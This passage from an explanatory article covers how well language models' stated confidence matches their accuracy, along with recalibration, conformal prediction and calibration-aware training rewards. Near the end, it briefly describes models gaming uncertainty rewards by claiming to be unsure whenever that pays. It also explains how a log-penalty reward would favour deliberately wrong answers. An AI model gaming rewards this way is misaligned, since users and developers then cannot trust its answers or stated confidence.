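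The test is small, and one person wrote all the questions. Models were right on the unknowable questions much more often than one time in four, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. The human comparison rests on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score of 0.105 was close to the best, but one person's score doesn't show how well people do in general.

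Refusals also affected the scores. Some models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers counted each unusable reply as a random guess at 25 percent. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 19 percent of the time, so its score partly reflects its rules about copyright.

### More reasoning

The three GPT-5 settings used the same underlying model. The Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning to 0.117 with standard reasoning, and was 0.121 with high reasoning. The scores varied between runs by about 0.01, and the ECE hardly changed. These data support a modest benefit from standard reasoning but no further benefit from high reasoning, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that calibration broadly follows reasoning effort.

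OpenAI's earlier reasoning models show how a better calibration score can mislead. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They used the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each group of answers, so that large gaps count for more:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}$$

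The older model, o1, was right 8 percent of the time with an average confidence of 93 percent, and its calibration error was 83 points. The newer model, o3, was right 20 percent of the time with an average confidence of 55 percent, and its calibration error was 34 points, which looks like a large improvement.

Han and colleagues then replaced o3's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100. The error was 36 points, about the same as before. The newer model had spread its confidence almost evenly across the scale. On a test where most answers are wrong, lower confidences reduce the error even if they don't fall on the incorrect answers.

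The ranking reversed on easy grade-school mathematics, where both models were right about 96 or 97 percent of the time. The older model stated 100 percent confidence on average and had an error of 4 points, while o3 stated 84 percent and had an error of 24. In general, o3 was less confident, which lowered its error on hard questions but raised it on easy ones. Its confidence still partly reflected difficulty, since its average was much lower on the harder test.

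Reasoning models also adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than other models in the LifeEval test, but they were no better at predicting their success on long programming tasks. Extra reasoning often helps, but a publisher that changes the reasoning setting can't assume that the success rate of answers given with 95 percent confidence has stayed the same or gone up.

### A different prompt

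Han and colleagues also changed their prompt slightly. They had asked o3 for an explanation of its answer, the answer itself and a confidence score, and they now asked it to explain the confidence score as well. On the mathematics questions, o3's calibration error fell from 24 points to 9, while its accuracy stayed at about 97 percent. This happened even though o3 did not explain its confidence score. The same change had no effect on the calibration of the other three models, so a prompt that improves one system's calibration may not improve another's.

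A prompt can change the success rate as well as the stated confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried five versions of each prompt on open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One version put the instruction before the text to be classified instead of next to the question. On two tests with short inputs, this lowered accuracy for all five of their main models, by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop, from 75 percent of news items sorted correctly to 28 percent. If a model's stated confidence stays the same after a drop like that, its overconfidence grows by 47 points.

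On two reasoning tests, the same change shifted accuracy by at most about 6 points. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the prompt. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a gap of 8 points between its best and worst prompts, while the larger Mistral-7B had a gap of 50 points.

The response scale is part of the prompt. A model that must choose a whole number from 0 to 10 can't state 95 percent, so it has to answer 9 or 10 instead. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared a request for a decimal between 0 and 1 with a request for a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the five main models answered 16 to 29 percent of questions correctly, and the decimals they stated were on average 60 to 78 percentage points too high. The models were still overconfident when asked for percentages, and for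 four of the five, their overconfidence changed by less than 10 points. The two requests also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

Rewording a question can expose contradictions in a system's confidence. Suppose it gives a 95 percent probability to "yes" when asked whether the Suez Canal opened before 1870, but only 70 percent to "no" when asked whether it opened in 1870 or later. Both answers make the same claim, so the two probabilities can't both be correct. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, tests for this by reordering, relabeling or negating the options in 120 questions and scoring how consistent the probabilities are.

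### The same answer in a different context

Confidence can be read from token probabilities without asking the model for a number, but the prompt still affects the result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed this by changing only the text before the answer. The experiment covered 20 combinations of five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions.

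1. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, under a prompt that asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right.
2. The researchers recorded the answer, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, and kept all three fixed from then on.
3. They fed the model the same answer again after different texts, and each time read off the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
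4. They combined these into one score with the geometric mean:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right)^{1/K}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token in an answer of $K$ tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets a score of 0.76, whereas multiplying the probabilities would give 0.43. This scoring method keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

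The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a sentence such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", so a reply that starts with "1869" is improbable even if the model would have named that year. The experiment supports this explanation, because telling the model to give only a short answer, without mentioning confidence, changed the comparison between token scores and stated confidence much more than moving the word "Answer:" did.

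The context changed how the token probabilities ranked the answers, as well as how high the probabilities were. Their AUROC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. The stated confidences were the same in both cases, so their AUROC stayed at 0.702. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability does, while one who used the original prompt would conclude the opposite.

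The average ECE of the token scores barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, but the direction of the error usually reversed. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

A user would have seen the same answer with the same stated confidence every time. Only the measurement changed, so these results don't mean that the models became surer of their answers. In a separate experiment on changes in stated confidence, Kim and Kang put an answer of their own choosing into the reply and let the model write only the probability. That probability depended on which of two correct forms of an answer they supplied, and it was barely higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones.

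### Whose answer the model is rating

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Markers in a chatbot's input separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They placed the same answer to an exam question in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

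The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it did not. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The average difference was 27 points when the models chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high", and 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true". By all three methods, every model was more confident in answers presented as its own.

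Presenting the answers as the user's also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages by an average of 0.18, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as a simple remedy. But the models in this experiment rated all four options for every question, so only a quarter of the answers were right, and almost anything that lowers confidence will look like an improvement. Suppose a system states 90 percent confidence and is right on 80 percent of the answers it chooses. Lowering its stated confidence by 18 points, to 72 percent, would make it underconfident by 8 points instead of overconfident by 10.

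The effect doesn't depend on that design, and it matters for anyone who asks for the model's confidence in a second step. One editor might ask "How sure are you?" after the model's answer, while another pastes the answer into a new conversation and asks whether it is right. They are using two different systems, so correct answers need to be counted separately for each.

### One name, several systems

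Companies often offer one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have the same parameters, but Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous uses. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Even if the model stated its confidence in the extra answers honestly, each stated number would cover a different mix of questions.

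When safeguards make a model refuse a question, a second model may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation company Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this combination was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when refusals were counted as failures. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they show how much the result depended on the second model. A stated confidence of "95 percent" from the combined system could have come from either model.

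A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures published at launch. OpenAI also revised Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

Tools change which questions a system can answer. Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions that a model got right only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Suppose the publisher's system looks up dates on the web and is right on 98 percent of the answers it gives at "95 percent". If the search service fails for a day and the model answers from memory, the rate might fall to 85 percent, and the editors would still see "95 percent" beside each date. A new document collection could also change the rate, because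 the model would pass on errors from different sources.

### Published figures for recent models

Scale AI ranks language models on the 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which span dozens of academic subjects, and reports RMS calibration errors based on the models' stated confidence. Scale runs the models without tools, as Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results for several well-known models.

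| Model | Success rate | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores in *ConfidenceBench*, with expected calibration errors of 7 and 9 points. The contrast with Humanity's Last Exam is more likely due to the exam's much harder questions than to its different measure of error. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it, so it contains an unusual number of questions that models get wrong while still stating high confidence. Part of the error may also come from the exam's answer key. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry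 and biology questions could be wrong.

All the models in the table are older than the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking includes some newer systems, but it doesn't list a calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, only a success rate of 46 percent.

More accurate systems generally have lower errors in Scale's ranking. Those below 10 percent accuracy have errors between 69 and 89 points, while the top ten, apart from Sonnet 5.5, have errors between 20 and 57. Much of this difference comes from how the error is calculated. A system that gives 90 percent confidence for every answer has an error of 85 points if it is right 5 percent of the time and 40 points if it is right half the time, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. Accuracy is also a poor predictor of any particular system's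 error. Two systems near the top of the ranking are right 46.5 and 46.4 percent of the time, but their errors are 20 and 51 points.

*ConfidenceBench* gives somewhat better evidence that capability helps, because its Brier score also reflects discrimination. Larger models nearly always scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 at low reasoning was a minor exception, scoring slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

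A more recent ranking, the Decision Index that Artificial Analysis updated in November 2026, covers specialized models that make decisions, such as choosing among options or extracting facts from documents. Each answer is scored from 0 to 100, with right answers above 50 and wrong ones below, and the model's confidence determines how far. Drex Max v1.1 and GLiDE v1.2 lead with 73, just ahead of Mammoth 27B with 72. Because the score combines correctness and confidence, an accurate but overconfident model could tie with a less accurate, better calibrated one, and a score of 73 is not a success rate at any stated confidence.

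### When to test again

The publisher needs to retest the system after any change that could affect its answers, the confidence it states, or which questions it answers.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, even under the same name | Test again |
| Different reasoning setting, temperature, prompt or response scale | Test again |
| Search or another tool added, removed or connected to new sources | Test again |
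| New safeguards, or a second model that answers refused questions | Test again |
| New program for extracting numbers from the replies | Rescore the saved replies |
| New page layout, or anything else the model never receives | Nothing |

Retesting can take little work, because the publisher can reuse its old questions if they are still held out. Answers that match the earlier ones have already been graded, so people need to grade only the new ones. The publisher then has to recount all the answers that now come with "95 percent", because the system may state a different confidence for the same answer. Running the old system twice shows how many replies differ by chance alone.

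Some changes happen without notice. A publisher should request a fixed, dated version of the model if it can, and otherwise repeat a sample of its questions about once a month. A sample of 50 answers given at "95 percent" would clearly show a fall in the success rate to 70 percent, but usually not a fall to 90 percent.

Until the new count is finished, the old success rate is a reasonable first guess about the new system, but no more than that.

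## Correcting a confidence number, and how far the correction carries

In the publisher's first test, answers given at "95 percent" were right 90 percent of the time, and those given at "70 percent" were right 67 percent of the time. The simplest correction is to show the editors the observed rates, 90 and 67, instead of the stated numbers. This works if a system states only a few numbers and each has a couple of hundred outcomes. If a system uses 30 numbers, most will have only a handful of outcomes, and their success rates will be mostly noise. Recalibration methods avoid this problem by fitting one rule to the whole scale.

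### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

*Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number, the temperature $T$. It changes a confidence $c$ to

$$g_T(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\sigma$ turns it back into a probability. At a stated 95 percent, the odds are 19 to 1, so the logit is about 2.94. A temperature of 2 halves it to 1.47, which $\sigma$ turns into about 81 percent. By the same arithmetic, 99 percent becomes 91 and 70 percent becomes 60. Temperatures above 1 move every number towards 50 percent, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it. The same formula controls a model's choice between two possible answers, but here it changes only the reported confidence, not the answers.

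The tester chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average log penalty on questions with known outcomes. For the publisher's 485 answers, that temperature is about 1.31. It changes 95 percent to 90 and 70 percent to 66, which corrects both levels almost exactly.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling often works better than more elaborate rules. For a network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out images from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0 percent. A rule with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5 percent because the rule fitted noise in the data.

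Temperature scaling can't move a number across 50 percent. If answers given at 95 percent are right only 40 percent of the time, even an enormous temperature brings the number down only to 50. *Platt scaling* can go further because it also has a shift, $b$:

$$g_{a,b}(c) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

When $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$, this is temperature scaling. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1.88$, it changes 95 percent to 40 percent and 70 percent to 19 percent.

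Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated confidence shouldn't get a lower corrected one. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at each of four confidence levels, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent, and is right on 60, 76, 72 and 88 percent of them. The success rate drops from 76 to 72 percent when stated confidence rises from 80 to 90, so the method merges those two levels and gives both their joint rate of 74 percent. The corrected numbers are 60, 74, 74 and 88. The method can fit any rising curve, but each corrected number depends on few outcomes, which is why Khan and Misri's corrections looked perfect on the items used to fit them and much worse on new ones.

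No temperature can lower a stated 100 percent, because its odds are infinite, so testers usually replace it with a number slightly below 1. If they choose 0.999999, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 99.9 percent. Lowering it to 90 percent would take a temperature of 6.3, which would also lower a stated 95 percent to 61 percent. If a system often says "100 percent," testers may therefore need to count separately how often those answers are correct.

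### The ranking of the answers doesn't change

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when $a$ is positive. This means that if one answer has higher confidence than another before the correction, it still does afterwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so these corrections don't change it.

In the earlier example with 200 answers, a Platt correction could turn stated confidences of 99 and 90 percent into calibrated confidences of 98 and 66 percent, but a listener would still check the same 50 answers and find the same errors. Isotonic regression can lose information by giving the same confidence to answers that had different ones.

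Correcting the number changes decisions if the listener uses a fixed cut-off. The publisher's editors accept answers unchecked at "95 percent", and after the correction no answer reaches that level, so the publisher should reconsider the cut-off. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested a rule that accepted an answer when its confidence was at least 50 percent. A Platt correction fitted on other subjects reduced the share of accepted answers from 74 to 37 percent, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

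### Why a new kind of question needs outcomes or an assumption

Suppose the publisher wants to use its system for a new subject, such as Ottoman land law. It has plenty of questions and the system's answers, but nobody who can say which answers are right. It might hope to work out a correction from the stated confidence, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers.

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that this can't be guaranteed to work. They compare two worlds in which the questions, the answers and everything else the system outputs are identical, and every answer comes with the same confidence. But 25 percent of the answers are right in one world and 75 percent in the other.

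A correction method has the same information in both worlds, so it returns the same number $q$ whether the true success rate is 0.25, as in the first world, or 0.75, as in the second. Its errors, $|q - 0.25|$ and $|q - 0.75|$, add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Stating 50 percent is off by 25 points in both worlds, and stating 95 percent is off by 70 points in the first and 20 in the second.

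Outcomes from other subjects don't help by themselves, because they too can be the same in both worlds. The publisher needs either outcomes from the new subject or a defensible assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

One such assumption is that the mix of questions has changed but the system is as reliable as before on each question. The tester can then reweight the old outcomes. In the earlier example, suppose the mix changes from four history questions for every legal question to equal numbers of each. The tester weights each history outcome by 0.5/0.8 and each legal outcome by 0.5/0.2, and gets the new success rate of 89 percent without grading any new answers.

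Reweighting only works if some of the old questions resemble the new ones. If the old questions cover history and contract law, for example, reweighting them can't make them represent questions about Ottoman land law. In Afrin and Shihab's natural tests, a simple program could identify a question's subject almost perfectly from its wording. With so little overlap between subjects, the reweighted correction did no better than the ordinary one. It did work in an artificial test they designed to have enough overlap.

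Another possible assumption is that a second, weaker model is calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such a model to correct a stronger one without knowing any outcomes. In the paper's example, a strong model gives a probability of 10 percent in half the cases and 70 percent in the other half, an average of 40 percent. A weaker model always gives 50 percent. If the weaker model is calibrated, the event happens half the time, so the strong model's probabilities are too low on average.

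Raising the two probabilities to 20 and 80 percent is the smallest change that removes the contradiction. It lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 for any true rates in the two halves that average 50 percent. Kong and colleagues prove that such a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the two models' full probabilities can't both be calibrated.

Researchers used base models to correct the confidence of their post-trained counterparts in three families of 8-billion-parameter models, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by more than 40 percent on common multiple-choice tests. The correction assumes that the base model is well calibrated. This is reasonable for these tests, since base models that answer directly are often well calibrated. But researchers know that only from comparing such models' confidence with outcomes on other questions, and it may not hold for a subject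 such as Ottoman land law.

### Carrying a correction from one subject to another

A publisher that has no outcomes for a new subject may reuse the correction it fitted on history questions. Afrin and Shihab measured how often such reuse makes confidence numbers less accurate. They used 13 models as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then stated the probability that the other model's answer was correct. The eight subjects included mathematics, reading comprehension, programming and summaries of conversations.

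A transfer is a correction fitted on one subject and applied to another for the same judge. The main comparison has eight small judges and 56 ordered pairs of subjects, for 448 transfers. Four larger judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 add 280 more. Repeating the main comparison with answers from a different model adds another 448, for a total of 1,176.

The table gives the results of the main comparison. A correction made a case worse if the Brier score on the new subject was higher than with no correction.

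| Correction | Fitted on | Cases made worse | 95 percent interval | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other subject | 34% | 18–48% | −0.052 |
| Isotonic regression | One other subject | 33% | 18–46% | −0.078 |
| Temperature scaling | One other subject | 13% | 2–26% | −0.147 |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other subjects pooled | 17% | 3–37% | −0.163 |
| Platt scaling | 16 outcomes from the new subject | 12% | 0–31% | −0.136 |
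| Temperature scaling | 16 outcomes from the new subject | 9% | 0–24% | −0.171 |

Platt scaling probably transfers worse because its shift can adjust to the old subject's success rate. If nearly all the answers in the old subject are right, the fit may set $a$ close to zero, giving every answer about the same high number. This happened in a fifth of the Platt fits. On a subject where half the answers are right, that number is far too high. Temperature scaling can't learn a subject's success rate this way, because it can only move numbers towards or away from 50 percent.

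The improvements look large mainly because the judges started out badly. Their average Brier score before correction was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50 percent every time. Temperature scaling with 16 outcomes from the new subject lowered the average to about 0.243. Most of the gain therefore came from removing extreme confidence, and the corrected numbers were still not very informative.

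Borrowed corrections did more harm when the original numbers were better. The four larger judges started with a score of 0.299, where lower is better, and Platt scaling from another subject made 55 percent of their cases worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the borrowed Platt correction raised its score by 0.052 on average. A correction fitted on 16 outcomes from the new subject lowered its score by 0.052 and never made it worse. This is only one judge, but the pattern makes sense because a correction has more room to make good numbers worse.

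Each subject had only 40 questions. Of these, 24 were used to fit a correction for other subjects or to test corrections when the subject was new, and 16 supplied the local outcomes, meaning those from the new subject. The same questions appear in many transfers, so the 448 results contain far less evidence than 448 independent results would. The intervals for 9 and 13 percent overlap almost entirely, so the comparison doesn't establish that 16 local outcomes beat a borrowed temperature. Still, temperature scaling with local outcomes was best or tied for best in all ten random splits of the data and in the repetition with another model's answers, where it made 5 percent of cases worse.

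The judges also had a reference answer and were rating other models' answers. A chatbot stating its confidence in its own answer has no reference answer, and models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. The percentages in the table may not apply to a chatbot's stated confidence, but the reason for Platt scaling's failures would still apply.

The difference between a system's success rates on the two subjects was a weak predictor of trouble. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25 in the main comparison, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 in the repetition. Confidence numbers can fail completely on the new subject even when the success rates are equal. Suppose a system gives 25 percent confidence to half its answers and 75 percent to the other half, and is right at exactly those rates on the old subject. If the rates swap on the new subject,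 half the answers are still right overall, but every confidence number is wrong by 50 points.

Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test that can prove a borrowed correction has failed. With 1,024 outcomes from each subject, it detected only 13 percent of the failures. They advise using the outcomes to fit a new temperature instead, which seems right when few outcomes are available. But 16 outcomes are only enough to choose a rough temperature. Even if 15 of the 16 answers are right, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 72 to 99 percent, so a publisher that needs to rely on a corrected 95 percent still has to test it on a larger set of new questions.

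### Conformal prediction

A different approach is to leave the confidence number alone and replace the single answer with a set of answers. *Conformal prediction* builds the set so that it contains the right answer at least 95 percent of the time. For dates, it could work like this:

1. Collect 199 held-out questions whose right answers are known, and record by how many years the system's answer misses on each.
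2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 190th. Suppose it is 6 years.
3. For each new question, report the system's answer plus or minus 6 years. "1869" becomes "1863 to 1875".

The promise rests on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 199 old questions and the new one is equally probable. The new question's error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the sorted list. The chance that it is among the 190 smallest is 190/200, or 95 percent. (Ties can only raise this.)

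This argument doesn't require the system to be accurate or its stated confidence to be calibrated. A system that dates events poorly will get a margin of 60 years instead of 6, but its sets will still contain the right date 95 percent of the time. For multiple-choice questions, the same method can use the probability the model gives to each option, and it will list several options when the model splits the probability among them.

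The 95 percent applies to the set as a whole, so "1863 to 1875" doesn't mean that 1869 has a 95 percent chance of being right. A 13-year range may be useless to editors who need one date, though its width shows roughly how precise the system is.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Tosses of Seidenfeld's two-headed or two-tailed coin are exchangeable but not independent, because each one reveals all the others. Questions drawn at random from one collection are exchangeable as long as the system stays the same. But if the old questions are about history and the new one is about Ottoman land law, the order matters and the argument fails. Conformal prediction does not get around the two-worlds proof, because it uses outcomes and assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the old ones.

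The 95 percent coverage is also an average over the different sets of 199 old questions that the tester could have drawn. If the draws are independent, the true coverage of a margin computed from one particular set typically differs from 95 percent by about 1.5 points. With only 19 old questions, it typically differs by nearly 5 points.

The coverage is also an average over the new questions. As with the pooled success rate for history and law, a method could reach 95 percent overall and still miss the right answer to one legal question in five. The tester can compute a separate margin for each subject, but a finite margin at 95 percent needs at least 19 outcomes per subject, and a stable one needs many more. A guarantee for each individual question would require outcomes for a group that contains only that question. Afrin and Shihab mention related work on sets that allow for an uncertain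 mix of question groups, but those sets also guarantee only average coverage.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

All these corrections come after the model has finished its training. Developers can also make calibration part of the training itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the answer's Brier penalty from that reward:

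$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating $q = p$. That leaves $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

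MIT EECS, in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, warns about a model that says "I'm 95 percent sure" when it is right half the time. Ordinary training gives that model an average of 0.5 points per answer, the same as an equally accurate model that says 50 percent. The new reward gives the overconfident model an average of 0.0475 points and the other model 0.25.

If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Adding the point for correctness removes that incentive, but it wouldn't if the log penalty replaced the Brier penalty. A model with a 50 percent chance of being right would then average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, so it would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose with zero confidence, which scores 0.

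Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence number. On held-out HotpotQA questions, its accuracy was 62 percent and its ECE was 0.03, compared with 63 percent and 0.37 after ordinary training. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, while the new model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

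They also tested both models on six sets of questions unlike those in the training.

| Question set | Success rate, new reward | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
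| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

The average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so some of the benefit carried over to new subjects. But the ECE on individual tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and on CommonsenseQA the new reward made calibration worse. The ordinarily trained model always stated between 85 and 100 percent confidence, which happened to suit CommonsenseQA because it was right about 90 percent of the time. The model trained with the new reward was right 91 percent of the time, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so it must have been mostly underconfident. Its stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the ordinarily trained model's did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

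The trained model's confidence numbers were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. When it gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 100 percent on unfamiliar subjects, though only one answer could be right.

### Criticisms and alternatives from 2026

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single reward for both accuracy and calibration makes a model less accurate. Answers with higher confidence tend to be right more often, so training that favors right answers also tends to raise the model's confidence. If the model is overconfident, calibration requires lowering its confidence, so the two goals push the same parameters in opposite directions. This is compatible with the result of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible outcome of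 training rather than how training proceeds.

Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the confidence number only for calibration. It also trains the number partly on the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, a steadier target than a single right or wrong outcome. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B was 4.3 points more accurate when trained with DCPO than with the combined reward. DCPO training also lowered the model's average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

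Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, train the model only for correctness and train a small extra network to predict from the model's activations whether each answer is right. On mathematics, this network had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.86 for the combined reward and 0.83 for DCPO. It adds about a fifth of a millisecond per answer. But it needs access to the activations, which outside users of a closed model don't have. It also doesn't change the number the model writes, so users benefit only if the developer displays the network's estimate.

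Studies disagree on how much the combined reward lowers accuracy. Ni and colleagues found it 9.9 points behind their method and DCPO 5.0 points behind. Wang and colleagues found no loss in their mathematics tests, where accuracy was 65.3 percent with the combined reward, 64.7 percent with DCPO and 64.2 percent with ordinary training. All three groups trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems from the same collection, so the disagreement probably comes from details of the training or the tests. Each group was also comparing the combined reward with its own method.

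A model can also learn to exploit rewards for expressing uncertainty, for example by claiming to be unsure whenever that gets a higher reward than trying to answer. *UCPO* (2026) addresses this by scoring the model's certain and uncertain attempts separately and adjusting the reward for uncertainty as the model improves and as questions get harder.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models to be consistent across many answers. They treat calibration as one case in which a model's description of itself should match its behavior. Such training often needs no answer key, but consistency alone can't make a model's stated confidence match its success rate, because a model can be consistently wrong. They recommend keeping an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency one.

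Wang and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a model gets feedback only on the numbers it outputs. If it outputs "95 percent" in 99 of 100 attempts, "60 percent" is rarely scored, and training changes the model's stated confidence very slowly. They therefore add a stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole scale.

In that stage, the model attempts each question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the attempt's score, which is 100 percent if right and 0 percent if wrong. If the model solves a question 60 percent of the time, its right attempts get a target of 80 percent and its wrong ones 30 percent. The average target is still 60 percent, but the separate targets also train the model to distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones. The researchers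 then choose examples so that every target value appears equally often.

The extra stage improved all five reward methods tested. With the combined reward, the ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The combined reward alone had raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, although discrimination hadn't improved during training. On general questions, which the training didn't cover, the five methods had ECEs between 0.24 and 0.48 without the extra stage and between 0.17 and 0.19 with it. If an ECE of 0.17 came entirely from overconfidence, spread evenly across the scale, answers given at 95 percent confidence would be right 78 percent of the time.
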